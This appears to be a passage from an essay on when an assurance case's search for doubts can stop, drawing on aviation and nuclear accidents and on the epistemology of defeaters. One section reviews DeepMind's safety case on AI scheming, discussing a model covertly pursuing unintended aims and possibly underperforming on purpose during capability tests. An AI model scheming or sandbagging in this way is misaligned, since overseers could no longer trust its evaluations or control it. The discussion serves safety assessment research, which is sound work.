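Rushby replies that the criterion helps developers dismiss nuisance doubts, because the file of a nearly complete case already contains answers to most new objections or to very similar ones. He leaves the problem of padding to good engineering management, which should check that each proposed defeater is relevant before anyone spends time on it.

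This reply does not help much early in a project, when few answers are on file. For a case that its developers consider finished, though, it provides a useful test. If a reviewer asks what happens in a power cut, the developers should be able to point to the page that deals with loss of power. If they need three weeks to find out, the answer was not in the case, so the doubt was probably not a nuisance and the delay is a sign that the case is unfinished.

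The time taken to resolve an objection can mislead. It may take a long time because the answer is somewhere in a badly indexed report, or because the reviewer keeps rejecting a good answer. A quick reply may not address the objection at all. The organisations behind the Nimrod could have answered any objection in seconds by saying that the aircraft was "safe anyway". What matters is whether the answer and its evidence were in the file before the reviewer asked.

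Organisers can also require reviewers to give reasons. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar and colleagues ask for an explicit rationale with every defeater, partly to prevent frivolous challenges. They also ask where in the system the defeater applies. They found that several defeaters in the literature amount to "Unless it doesn't work", which gives developers nothing to investigate. But a strict rule would also exclude a nurse's remark only that old keypads look shabby, which might have led to the worn print. It seems better to let people record a vague worry and then help them make it specific.

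### The review of DeepMind's scheming case

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues tried out this kind of challenge on a safety case that Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025. The case concerns scheming, in which an AI model covertly pursues aims that its developers did not intend. Its top claim is that the model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, could not cause severe harm in use inside the company even if it had such aims. In outline, the argument is:

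1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both basic situational awareness, meaning some understanding of its own circumstances, and an ability to act unnoticed that matches the most skilled humans.
2. The model lacks at least one of these abilities.
3. Therefore the model could not cause severe harm.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. DeepMind supported the first premise with published research and its own threat analysis, and the second with tests on tasks meant to stand in for the real abilities.

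Six reviewers each spent about one day a week on the case for three months, about four person-months in total. DeepMind clarified the top claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end. Otherwise, the review was a single round with no exchange of objections and answers. The team included Bloomfield and used his method, Assurance 2.0, so the review demonstrates the method but doesn't test it independently.

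Each reviewer first read the case alone and wrote down doubts. The team then examined the case's scope and logic, built a model of the system, worked out how severe harm might arise, weighed the evidence and wrote counter-cases. To check the logic, two reviewers each took a branch of the argument and then criticised each other's work.

Some of the most serious problems were in the wording of the top claim. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" in the case, so the reviewers chose their own threshold: losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. They could not tell whether "the model" included the tools and memory that people might connect to it. "Internal deployment" could have meant use within DeepMind or across Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs services that billions of people use. Anyone deciding whether to deploy the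 model would need to know which, because the possible harm differs greatly between the two.

DeepMind based the first premise partly on the claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. The reviewers looked for counterexamples and found two incidents that required no exceptional ability to act unnoticed. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million.

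The CrowdStrike example is stronger than the Knight Capital one because Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' own threshold of $1 billion. Both incidents were accidents at other companies, so DeepMind could reply that its oversight is stricter, or that its claim was only about deliberate harm. But it would then have to describe that oversight and revise the claim, and the published case does neither. The counterexamples therefore show that the premise needs more support, but not that a model could cause severe harm at DeepMind.

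The evidence for the second premise was weaker than it first appeared. The reviewers judged that the tests moderately supported the narrow claim that the model performed poorly on DeepMind's tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities that matter in real use. Two reviewers also considered how probable the results would be if the claims were true and if they were false. They found this a good way to examine the evidence from different angles, but its outputs were not directly useful.

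The team developed its three most promising lines of attack into counter-cases:

- The tests cannot justify the claim, because they cover a narrow range of behaviour and nobody has ruled out that the model deliberately underperformed.
- The case relies on human oversight without specifying it, and it compares AI systems with human employees although AI systems work much faster and can produce more than people can review.
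- Tests of the product are not enough for a decision this serious. In aviation, nuclear power and medicine, developers must also provide evidence about their processes and their organisation.

The counter-case about oversight builds on several possible defeaters that DeepMind had already published itself. The reviewers also questioned how long the case would remain valid. DeepMind expected it to cover immediate successors of the model within four months, but during those months its engineers would be trying to improve situational awareness and planning, because these abilities make a product more useful.

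The reviewers never assessed the residual risk, which is the risk left after the developers have dealt with the doubts they can. DeepMind had called its own defeaters important but expected the case to hold in the near future. The reviewers took this to mean that DeepMind had accepted the defeaters as residual doubts, but they found no estimate of the risks and no explanation of why the risks were acceptable. A defeater that nobody has investigated could be negligible or decisive, so the reviewers could not add up the risks or compare them with a threshold. For the same reason, they did not try to estimate confidence in the top claim.

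In Assurance 2.0 terms, the case was still open, so it could not yet be indefeasible. The reviewers note that with closer contact they could have rejected the case early, on grounds they found almost immediately, and asked for the missing information before spending more time on it.

The reviewers also could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide about deploying Gemini 2.5 or had published it as research. They applied the standard for a deployment decision. If it was research, there was no decision for their doubts to change, and the gaps matter much less. They say the case is unusually explicit compared with most public justifications for deploying such models, and that its shortcomings reflect the state of the field.

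Much of what the team developed over the following weeks was already in the members' separate first notes, taken together. Reviewers with more experience of AI and safety assurance saw more at this stage. A first reading by several well-chosen people may therefore reveal a lot for the time it takes. At the end, the team went back to those notes and found significant points that it had never followed up, such as the assumption that a model either can scheme or cannot, with nothing in between. Four person-months had not been enough for the reviewers to pursue all their own doubts.

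### Checklists and cards

Reviewers who work without a checklist tend to find the kinds of doubt they are used to. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025) offer a checklist in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*. They searched twenty years of literature for safety arguments with published defeaters and added some of their own on small drones, which gave them material from ten papers. Two of them independently labelled the defeaters and then agreed on seven categories.

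| Category | Example for a small drone |
|---|---|
| Logical fallacy | The drone receives a signal on the ground, so it will receive one in the air |
| Context | Strong wind drains the battery faster than expected |
| Validity of evidence | The wind tests did not include turbulence |
| Requirements | Nobody required the diagnostics to check the communications system |
| Structure | There is no backup transmitter |
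| Adversary | Somebody deliberately jams the communications |
| Uncertainty | Random turbulence makes the drone fail to avoid an obstacle |

The checklist's context category includes environmental factors. If the keypad developers had gone through the checklist, they would have had to ask what the keys are exposed to in a hospital, and somebody might have thought of disinfectant. But the checklist doesn't supply the answer, and a team that knew nothing about hospital cleaning could still have written "none".

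The uncertainty category also includes "unknown unknowns", such as an unforeseen phenomenon that makes a drone misidentify obstacles. This entry is a reminder that the list may be incomplete, but it doesn't help reviewers find what is missing. Gohar and colleagues warn that fixed categories may limit people's creativity, and that a list drawn from the literature may reinforce familiar patterns. They have not yet tested whether reviewers find more with the taxonomy than without it.

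The 2026 defeater cards are for recording doubts that someone has already found. They are based on 16 criteria for good documentation, which Gohar and colleagues grouped under the questions what, why, who, when, where and how. One sample card concerns a drone that combines three kinds of sensor to detect other aircraft. The developers had assumed that the extra sensors made detection more reliable. Under "why", the card records that if the sensors are badly calibrated, combining them can amplify their shared errors. It also records delays of more than 1.5 seconds in evasive manoeuvres on two of eight test flights. Without these details, a developer told only that sensors may disagree would not have known how seriously to take the doubt.

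For an assessor, the most useful field may be "who", which records the expertise of the people who raised and examined the doubt. If every card in the keypad's file listed only software engineers, the assessor could see that nobody with experience of a ward had taken part. The cards do not prevent what Gohar and colleagues call defeater hacking, in which developers choose or classify defeaters to make a case look robust. A file can contain fifty cards about trivial doubts and still omit the serious one. Gohar and colleagues suggest third-party assessment as one remedy.

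### Defeaters from language models

Language models can produce objections in seconds, without the worry about offending developers that can restrain a human reviewer. *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, 2025) describes two evaluations of a method in which a model proposes defeaters and engineers decide what to do with them. In one, three reviewers assessed 171 defeaters for two real assurance cases, one for a car's adaptive cruise control and one for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's particle accelerator. In the other, eight practitioners used the method while they worked on assurance cases.

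The team wanted each defeater to specify what was wrong, where in the argument it was wrong and why it mattered. "There might be an unconsidered factor somewhere" is too vague to qualify. A useful defeater for the cruise control was that the case did not consider incorrect sensor inputs, so the test objectives might be incomplete.

About 52% of the 171 defeaters were concrete in all three respects, and only about 5% were irrelevant or incoherent beyond repair. The practitioners added about 32% of the generated defeaters to their cases and found the method especially useful as a check after their own first attempt. In the user study, about 23% of the defeaters came only from the people and 30% only from the model, so the two together raised more doubts than either did alone. The model was GPT-4, which is now several generations old, and current models would probably do better.

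Viger argues that a model's mistakes are fairly harmless here, because a false objection makes engineers too cautious rather than too confident. This is true of any single objection, but engineers who spend a month on false objections have less time for real ones. A team might also decide to stop because a model found nothing serious.

It is also hard to say which defeaters are good. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, re-analysed the scores of two expert raters, who had marked each part of a defeater 0 for absent, 1 for generic or 2 for specific and reasonable. They used Cohen's kappa, which measures how far two people agree beyond what chance would produce:

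κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The highest kappa was 0.442, for where the problem lay in the cruise-control case. For why the problem mattered in the same case, the raters agreed on 42 of 75 defeaters, or 56%. But both gave high marks so often that chance alone would have produced about 57% agreement, so kappa was −0.024. Their scores therefore contain little information about which defeaters gave the better reasons.

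Rohlinger and colleagues then trained a program on defeaters the raters agreed about and tested it on the rest. They report an average score of 0.84 out of 1 against both raters' ratings together, but the program scored between 0.43 and 0.69 against either rater alone. It also gave the top mark to almost everything, including 40 of 42 explanations of why a problem mattered in the cruise-control case. A program like this may be more consistent than two people without being right. Reviewers also most need to know whether a defeater could change a decision, and a specific, reasonable one may still be too minor to do so.

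Bloomfield (2025) describes a less formal trial in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*. He had ChatGPT and Gemini Pro extract claims from an engineering project's report and look for defeaters. Their lists covered similar core risks, such as faulty tools and missing requirements, but each included some doubts that the other missed.

Bloomfield used the overlap to guess how many doubts neither model had found. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by tagging one catch, releasing it, and seeing how many tagged fish turn up in the next. If the lists contain n₁ and n₂ doubts, with m in common, the estimated total is

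N = n₁ × n₂ / m.

Suppose each list contains 24 doubts and 8 are on both. The models have found 40 different doubts, and the estimated total is 24 × 24 / 8 = 72, so 32 are still missing. Bloomfield's figures were similar, with about 40 found and about 70 in all.

He calls this speculation and says the figures are not meaningful. The formula assumes that the lists are independent, but the models probably learned from much of the same material and so list many of the same doubts. If that raised the overlap from 8 to 12, the estimate would fall to 48 and only 12 doubts would seem to be missing. The models would look more thorough because they shared blind spots. The formula also assumes that all doubts are equally easy to find, and it does not show which missing ones matter.

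Neither model found the defeater that Bloomfield considered most important, although both found its general class. The exchange helped him understand the project, but he also found it "somewhat addictive". He warns that long lists can swamp the key issues and displace thinking. Reviewers should probably write their own lists before using models, so that the output adds to their thinking.

### Recording unease

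A manager who has to approve a system may feel uneasy about it without being able to name a defeater. Some of the DeepMind reviewers have proposed a way to use that unease. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) fear that teams working under time pressure with AI-written documents may produce a coherent case that nobody properly understands. They want each decision-maker to write a Personal Understanding Statement, a small assurance case for the claim "My understanding is sufficient to make decision D".

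The decision-maker must show that they can explain, reason about, predict, challenge and revise the decision, its framing, the system in its surroundings, and the argument for the system's safety. The statement includes a register of what the decision-maker does not understand and whether each gap matters. It also has a place to record unease, which the authors treat as a clue to defeaters that nobody has yet put into words.

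A manager might write of the valve controller, "I do not understand how the pressure sensor fails, and I feel uneasy that all the tests were indoors". Neither remark is a defeater yet. A reviewer could turn the second into a question about cold weather, and might then find that the sensor reads low in frost.

The authors worked through the idea for a fictional robotics company that wants to use an AI coding agent. They also devised tests of a decision-maker's understanding but have not yet tried them on anyone. Unease is also an uncertain guide, since it may depend on how familiar a technology is rather than how safe it is. Managers may not want to sign a list of things they do not understand, especially if lawyers could read it after an accident. The register is still worth trying, because it takes little effort and collects worries that would be left out if people had to give a full rationale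 for them.

### What a challenge can establish

A single credible doubt refutes the claim that none remains, provided that it could change the decision and the case does not answer it. Such a doubt does not show that the system is unsafe, but it gives reason to question how well the developers searched, because an outsider found something they had missed. If the keypad developers responded to the nurse's remark only by choosing a more durable ink, they would fix one fault without explaining why nobody had visited a ward. They should also find out what else they might have missed by not visiting one, and then submit the revised case to another challenge.

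An unproductive challenge supports the claim only as far as the reviewers were likely to find a decisive doubt if there was one. Suppose that, before the review, there is a 50% chance that the case contains such a doubt. If the reviewers had an 80% chance of finding it and find nothing, the probability that it is there falls to

0.5 × 0.2 / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5) ≈ 17%.

If they had only a 20% chance of finding it, the probability falls just to 44%, and the review has changed very little.

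An assessor can judge whether these chances were high or low, although nobody can measure them exactly. The report of an unproductive review should therefore record who took part, what they knew about the system and its users, how long they had, what information the developers withheld, and which doubts they did not have time to pursue.

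## What accidents and operating records show about stopping too early

Even a thorough review can miss a decisive doubt, and people may find out only after an accident. Official inquiries describe how developers, operators and regulators came to stop looking too early. They cannot show how often this happens, because they examine systems that failed. Estimating the frequency requires records of many systems in service, including the successful ones.

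### The hazards left open on the Nimrod

On 2 September 2006, RAF Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and ignited on a hot duct. The British government published Charles Haddon-Cave's inquiry as *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Its executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, concludes that careful work on the safety case would have prevented the loss.

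The manufacturer, BAE Systems, did most of that work. When it handed over the results in 2004, it had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The fatal fire hazard, H73, had both labels, so the two percentages probably overlap. BAE nevertheless gave the impression that it had finished. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off the work without reading any of the reports. Haddon-Cave (2017) recalls in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that this happened in a PowerPoint session.

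Anyone applying the indefeasibility criterion would have had to reject the case at that meeting, because it was still open. Reading the list would have been enough to see this, without imagining any new hazard.

The next step would have been harder to catch. The Ministry of Defence team reviewed the outstanding hazards and classed H73 as "Tolerable". This was much like accepting a residual doubt, so an assessor would have had to ask why the team considered the risk tolerable. Fuel could reach a 400-degree pipe in a bay with no fire suppression, and the aircraft had a history of fuel leaks. The aircraft's crews and engineers could have pointed this out, but none of them took part in the safety case and few knew it existed. *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (Haddon-Cave, 2013) also describes a culture that rewarded conformity over awkward questions.

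### Fukushima and the 737 MAX

In March 2011, a tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and its operator, TEPCO, could not keep the reactors cool. Japan's parliament set up an independent commission, NAIIC, to investigate. Its chairman wrote that the disaster "could and should have been foreseen and prevented", according to International Business Times UK's *Fukushima Tsunami Nuclear Disaster Man-Made, Investigation Finds*. In its summary, quoted in beSpacific's *Report*, the commission blames collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO, rather than the incompetence of any individual.

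TEPCO is widely reported to have had an internal estimate of a tsunami much higher than the plant's defences could withstand, and not to have strengthened them in time. A company might reasonably check such an estimate before building a wall. But until it has, the doubt remains, and anyone who decides to keep the reactors running in the meantime has to count that doubt as part of the risk.

The criterion covers this situation if the assessors treat the estimate as credible. If a regulator is too close to the operator, the two can agree that the estimate is not credible and declare the case indefeasible. A review from the International House of Japan (2026) cites the view that a habit of questioning assumptions might have helped TEPCO deal with the tsunami.

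Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. By the usual account, an automatic function called MCAS pushed the nose down because a single sensor gave a false reading. Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise the problem and correct it. Rushby says that the MCAS software met its requirements, as far as anyone knew in 2020, and that the mistakes were in the requirements. More tests against the same requirements would therefore have kept passing.

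A reviewer could have found the weakness by asking what would happen if the sensor failed, as one would ask about the valve controller's pressure sensor. One could also test the assumption about pilots by putting ordinary crews in a simulator with a failed sensor and all the alarms it sets off.

Rushby intends his approach to ensure that people "reliably" detect and reject errors like those behind Fukushima and the 737 MAX. The claim has some merit, since in both cases a fairly ordinary question, requiring no new science, would have exposed the problem. But Rushby does not test it, and people who know how an accident happened easily overestimate how obvious its cause was. A fair test would give reviewers the documents for a mix of systems, without telling them which ones later failed, and would count false alarms as well as successes.

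The organisations had also neglected duties they already had. In *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230*, published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, BAE Systems acknowledged failings in how it applied its own procedures. Rushby himself writes that Boeing apparently failed to apply the existing guidelines for aircraft safety "with any diligence". An organisation that neglects those guidelines may neglect a stricter criterion too, so "reliably" is too strong unless independent assessors apply the criterion, see all the evidence and have the power to refuse approval.

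### Aloha 243 and reasonable mistakes

On 28 April 1988, an 18-foot strip of fuselage tore off Aloha Airlines Flight 243, a Boeing 737, at 24,000 feet over Hawaii. A flight attendant fell to her death and 65 people were injured, but the pilots landed the plane. Downer (2010) argues in *Anatomy of a Disaster* that better organisation cannot prevent accidents of this kind.

Engineers had expected any tear in the fuselage to stay small. Metal straps divided the skin into panels ten inches square, so that a crack would turn at a strap and open a flap, releasing the air safely. The design allowed for tears of up to 40 inches. Boeing tested this by driving two 15-inch blades into a pressurised section, because it thought a broken engine blade would do the worst damage. The tears stayed within the limit. Boeing also pressurised and depressurised half a fuselage 150,000 times, twice the design life,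 and found no major cracks.

The aircraft that failed was 19 years old and had flown in warm, salty air. Its aluminium sheets were poorly bonded, which let salt water in between them. As the metal corroded, tiny cracks formed at a row of rivet holes and then suddenly joined into one crack too long for the straps to stop. The fatigue test had used a new, properly bonded fuselage in a dry laboratory. Boeing later tested an old fuselage too, but it was properly bonded and had not been flying in Hawaii.

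Downer calls this an epistemic accident, one caused by a belief about a technology that proves false even though people had good reasons to hold it. The engineers believed that cracks grew slowly enough for inspectors to find them in time, and laboratory work and decades of experience supported this. Their case might have been indefeasible on the confidence reading even though it was wrong.

The example is not as clear as Downer needs. The official investigators criticised the airline's maintenance programme, although the airline replied that it had complied with the regulator's requirements. The industry also knew that flaws in some early 737s led to cracking. A reviewer could have asked whether anyone had tested a badly bonded fuselage after years in salt air.

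Downer answers that every test leaves something out. Engineers have to rely on their existing theories to decide which differences from real use matter. Testing every combination of age, climate and manufacturing defect would take hundreds of aircraft and several decades. Downer's *Rational Accidents* extends the argument to other complex technologies, where undetectable errors can remain after even the most rigorous assessment. This seems right, whatever one thinks of Aloha's maintenance. A reviewer can list fifty ways a test differs from service without knowing which one will matter, and the engineers may have a reasonable but mistaken answer to each.

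Accidents can also come from combinations of faults that engineers understand individually. The sociologist Charles Perrow calls these normal accidents. By his account, a blocked filter, closed backup valves, a hidden warning light and a stuck relief valve combined to cause a near-catastrophe at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Bloomfield and Rushby require developers to consider hazards in combination, but a system with 1,000 possible minor faults has about 166 million groups of three.

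### What 90% confidence is worth

Rushby does not claim that a sound case rules out failure. He uses a formula to show how confidence in a case affects the chance of failure. Let p be the probability that a system has no faults (in the earlier deployment example, p was the probability that the system was unsafe). Let f be the probability that it fails on any one demand, such as a flight, if it does have a fault. The probability that it survives n demands is

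p + (1 − p)(1 − f)ⁿ.

A system without faults always survives, which gives the first term. The second is the probability that the system has a fault but survives all n demands.

With p = 0.9, f = 0.0001 and n = 1,000, the probability of survival is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.0%. For 100,000 demands, it is just above 90%. The next table compares these figures with those for a system that certainly has a fault.

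| Number of demands | Survival if p = 0.9 | Survival if p = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99.0% | 90.5% |
| 10,000 | 93.7% | 36.8% |
| 100,000 | 90.0% | 0.005% |

If p is the probability that a system has no faults, its chance of surviving never falls below p, however long it is in use. This is why Rushby thinks confidence in the assurance case matters so much for aircraft, which must survive far more flights than anyone could test. A good case makes less difference in the short run, because even a faulty system will probably survive 1,000 demands.

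The formula also shows which faults are most dangerous. Suppose the developers test a system on 1,000 demands before putting it into service for another 99,000. The probability that it passes the tests and then fails in service is

(1 − p)[(1 − f)¹⁰⁰⁰ − (1 − f)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰].

With p = 0.9 and f = 0.1, this is practically zero, because the tests would almost certainly reveal the fault. If f is one in ten million, it is about 0.1%, because the fault would probably never appear. But if f is one in ten thousand, it is about 9%. The developers should worry most about faults that are rare enough to escape testing but common enough to appear in service.

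The formula assumes that f stays the same and that one demand does not affect the next. These assumptions suit software better than an ageing fuselage, which becomes more likely to fail with every flight.

Rushby treats Fukushima and the 737 MAX as failures of the assurance process, and argues that such failures do not invalidate his analysis. In one sense he is right, because a badly applied method says little about a well-applied one. But an assessor who uses the formula may not know which kind of work produced the case. Suppose good work would justify 92% confidence that the system has no faults, and poor work only 50%. If there is a 10% chance that the work was poor, the assessor's p should be

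0.9 × 92% + 0.1 × 50% = 87.8%.

This is below the 90% that Rushby uses as an example of enough confidence to certify aircraft software.

### How many successes make a record

Rushby explains 90% confidence by imagining ten systems that have passed the same kind of evaluation. At most one of them should ever have a critical failure in operation. He admits that this requirement is demanding and that nobody can demonstrate it definitively.

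A perfect record of ten systems is not enough to support the figure. If each system had only a 90% chance of surviving, all ten would still survive about 35% of the time. To be 95% confident that the chance is at least 90%, the developers need enough successes that a lower chance would have produced them less than 5% of the time. They therefore need the smallest number of systems, m, for which

0.9ᵐ ≤ 0.05.

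The left side is about 0.052 with 28 systems and 0.047 with 29, so the developers need 29 comparable systems without a critical failure. If one system has failed, they need 46.

Successes can also be counted too early. A count made in 1987, a year before Aloha 243, would have included the early 737 fuselage. The 29 successes support a 90% chance of surviving for as long as those systems did, not a 90% chance of having no faults, because a faulty system can survive that long by luck.

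The best record Rushby offers is for aircraft software. As of 2020, he wrote, no civil aircraft had suffered a catastrophic failure attributed to software that met Level A, the most demanding level of the DO-178B and DO-178C guidelines. The record is impressive, but he does not say how many systems it covers. It also excludes failures caused by faulty requirements, so Rushby does not count the 737 MAX crashes against it, although passengers need the whole aircraft to be safe.

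The record supports the guidelines more directly than the indefeasibility criterion, because developers at Level A had to meet a list of objectives (71 in DO-178C) and did not have to argue that no credible doubt remained. Rushby therefore recommends that people who write cases for very critical systems start from such guidelines instead of inventing new arguments.

Developers of a new kind of system do not have 29 predecessors to count. They can rely on the record of older systems only if they can show that the differences do not matter, and they have the least experience with those differences. Downer expects epistemic accidents to be more common in innovative systems for this reason. He explains that aircraft manufacturers were slow to replace aluminium with composite materials partly because they would have lost decades of knowledge about how aluminium ages. In 1980, the head of the US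 aviation regulator told Congress that understanding aircraft takes fifty to seventy years.

Assuming that other industries can copy aviation's success is also risky. In a separate paper, Downer argues that calculations of a new airframe's reliability work in practice for reasons largely specific to aviation, even though they cannot work in principle.

A long record may cover less than it seems to. The people who thought the Nimrod was "safe anyway" could cite thirty years of flying. But British Aerospace had added permanent air-to-air refuelling equipment in about 1989, so the earlier flights provided no evidence about the most likely source of the fuel. The air force also began to use the fleet more heavily in the late 1990s.

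### When to reopen a closed case

An assurance case relies on the evidence available when people approve it. Diemert and colleagues therefore propose incremental assurance, in which the case also contains a plan for gathering more evidence later. For each important doubt, the developers write a rule for how much confidence each combination of evidence would justify.

In the simplest example, the doubt is that a sorting program has a defect. Code inspection and tests together justify moderate confidence that it has none. If the developers later add a formal proof, the rule allows high confidence.

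A second example comes from air traffic control. Two aircraft in the same airspace sometimes have the same identification code, and controllers might then see one aircraft's altitude displayed for the other. The developers have simulated how the system detects duplicate codes, but they have not yet analysed whether the simulations cover all the hazardous situations. Under the rule, this justifies only low confidence in the range of the simulations, which prevents high confidence that the system detects duplicates in time.

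Evidence from service can also lower confidence. If field trials show the software misbehaving, a defeater that the developers had resolved may become credible again. Diemert and colleagues leave open how to calculate the combined effect of several uncertain pieces of evidence, but developers can still decide beforehand what would make them reopen the case. The accidents suggest several triggers:

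- A failure or near miss contradicts the case. A hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod in November 2004, and the inquiry concluded that this should have been a "wake up call".
- Engineers modify the system, as they did when they fitted the Nimrod's refuelling equipment.
- People use the system more heavily, for longer or in a different environment than the evidence covers.
- An assumption in the case proves false in another system.

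An unexplained failure should also reopen a case. Two de Havilland Comet airliners broke up in the first four months of 1954. The first fell into the sea, and Downer recounts that investigators could not work out why it had failed. The second failed from the same cause, metal fatigue that began at the corners of the square windows. After the first loss, a defeater could have stated that something unknown had destroyed an aircraft and might destroy another, even though nobody could yet have identified the window corners.

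In Rushby's formula, a single failure caused by a fault in the system reduces p to 0, because the system is then certain to have a fault. With f at 0.0001, the system would still have a 90.5% chance of surviving the next 1,000 demands, but almost no chance of surviving 100,000. Repairing the fault does not automatically restore p to 0.9, because the developers' methods missed one fault and may have missed others.

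A system can sometimes stay in service after its assurance case is reopened. Until somebody resolves the new defeater, people have to decide again whether the risk is acceptable. They might limit how the system is used, as the Nimrod's operators could have done by suspending air-to-air refuelling.

None of this works if the people who see the problems cannot access the assurance case. Haddon-Cave found that military safety cases often sat on shelves or in databases that front-line staff could not easily reach. A nurse who notices that the 8 on a keypad looks like a 3 needs to know whom to tell, and that person must be able to find the claim that the markings are unambiguous and flag it as doubtful.

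## Can the condition be checked, or does it restate the problem?

When developers declare a case indefeasible, an assessor can inspect the answers to the recorded doubts, the evidence for each side-claim and the review reports. But the condition also covers doubts that nobody has recorded. A sceptic could object that assessors would have to rule out doubts they do not know about, so the criterion only renames the completeness problem.

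### The sceptic's case

The objection takes a different form for each reading of the condition. On the factual reading, the condition requires that no decisive doubt exists, and a case file cannot settle whether one does. Two teams could eliminate the same six doubts about their keypads with the same evidence and produce identical files. Neither file would mention the ink, but one team might happen to have chosen an ink that resists disinfectant. The condition may then hold for that team's keypad and not for the other, but an assessor could not detect the difference from the files.

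On the imagination reading, the condition is met if assessors cannot think of a decisive doubt. This is easy to check, but assessors who know the least about the system are the least likely to think of one. A nurse would raise doubts that the keypad engineers did not have, so a manager who wanted quick approval would have a reason to leave nurses out of the assessment.

The confidence reading avoids this, because a team that has hardly searched is not justified in feeling confident. But the team then needs evidence that it searched well enough, and an assessor can doubt that evidence too. Suppose the developers of the valve controller claim that they have found every hazard:

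- Four analysts spent a month on the hazard analysis. But did their method suit this controller?
- The method worked on 20 earlier controllers. But were those similar enough?
- An engineer compared the designs and judged that they were. But did the engineer compare everything that matters?

The last question is the one the developers started with, namely whether somebody has left something out.

Some of Rushby and Bloomfield's proposals could lead to this regress. Rushby suggests justifying 90% confidence in one assurance case with a separate assurance case, based largely on experience with similar methods. Bloomfield and Rushby also plan to describe a "metacase", a case about the case. The metacase is a sensible place for evidence about the search for doubts, but if developers may stop only when it is itself indefeasible, they will need another case to show that it is. The sceptic concludes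 that developers must keep writing cases for ever, argue in a circle, or stop at something they have not justified. Ancient Greek sceptics raised the same difficulty about beliefs in general.

### Williams's objection about knowing that you know

Rushby took the criterion from the defeasibility theory of knowledge, where philosophers have debated a related problem. In *Not knowing you know*, Williams (2015) objected to what the theory implies about knowing that one knows something. Williams (2016) sets out the argument in detail in *Still a New Problem for Defeasibility*. Suppose you see rain falling, and so know that it is raining.

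1. According to the theory, knowing this partly consists in there being no truth that would undermine your justification.
2. To know that you know it, you must therefore know that there is no such truth.
3. You could find this out only by reflection alone or by examining every truth.
4. Reflection cannot reveal every fact that might undermine a belief based on experience, and nobody can examine every truth.
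5. You therefore do not know that you know that it is raining.

Williams thinks people can obviously know that they know such things, so he rejects the theory. His argument doesn't apply to arithmetic, because someone who sees that 2 + 2 must be 4 can tell by reflection that no truth will undermine this.

Klein considered a simpler version of the objection in 1971. He replied that a person's belief that they know something can itself be true, justified and free of defeaters. Williams thinks this misses the point, because the question was whether the person could know that their original belief has no defeaters, not whether the second belief has any.

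Borges (2016), in *A Failed Twist to an Old Problem*, defends Klein with an ordinary example. He sees a computer screen in front of him and knows that he is not drugged, that his eyesight is normal, and so on. He argues that all this evidence puts him in a position to know that his belief has no defeater. Williams asks how Borges could tell by reflection that he is not looking at a realistic copy of a screen. He also objects that Borges assumes what he needs to prove, because nobody can know that they are seeing a screen normally without knowing that the screen is there.

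Gordon (2021), in *What Does It Take to Know that You Know?*, instead denies that people must know there is no defeater to know that they know. If they had to, Gordon points out, they would need to study epistemology first. People knew that their cups contained water long before anyone discovered that water is H₂O. Similarly, knowledge might require the absence of defeaters even if most people who know that they know something have never heard of defeaters. He accepts that the objection might succeed if "no defeater" were part of the concept of knowledge, as "three-sided" is part of the concept of a triangle. But young children seem to have the concept of knowledge and probably lack the concept of a defeater.

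Gordon's reply may well save the theory, but it does not help an assessor. Someone who knows no chemistry can know that a cup contains water but cannot certify that it contains H₂O. An assessor who declares a case indefeasible certifies that no decisive doubt remains, and so has to explain how anyone could know that.

Borges's reply is more useful here, because assessors often have evidence about whether conditions are normal. Williams's list of ways to find out also seems too short. People know that nobody alive is four metres tall, even though no one has measured every living person. Williams himself mentions that a good record of past perception would give some support for trusting perception now. Assessors may have a comparable record for a familiar kind of controller, but with a new kind they are still trying to find out what normal conditions are.

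On the confidence reading, the criterion requires justified confidence about credible doubts rather than knowledge of all truths, so Williams's objection does not refute it. The objection does count against anyone who claims to *know* that a case is indefeasible.

The sceptic might insist that assessors are not justified until they can also justify their justification, and so on. This demand resembles the KK principle, which states that anyone who knows something also knows that they know it. In *KK is Wrong Because We Say So*, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue against KK with a character called Doubting Dudley. Knowing that he has hands is the first level of knowledge, knowing that he knows it is the second, and so on. Dudley says that he has the first level but not the hundredth. He believes this, and he never believes anything he knows to be false, so he does not know that he has the hundredth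 level. If KK were true, knowing that he has hands would be enough for him to have the hundredth level and to know that he has it.

If KK is false, a similar principle about justification may be false too, and assessors could be justified without an endless series of further justifications. But other people have to rely on their decision, so the assessors must also be able to show their reasons.

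### Can anyone dismiss a doubt without knowing what it is?

In Rushby's original wording, a case is indefeasible if no new information would change assessors' evaluation of it. But how can assessors know this without knowing what the information is? Suppose an engineer gives them a sealed envelope of information about the valve controller. It might contain a complaint about the colour of the casing or a photograph of the valve stuck open. The assessors would be foolish to promise to approve the controller whatever the envelope contained.

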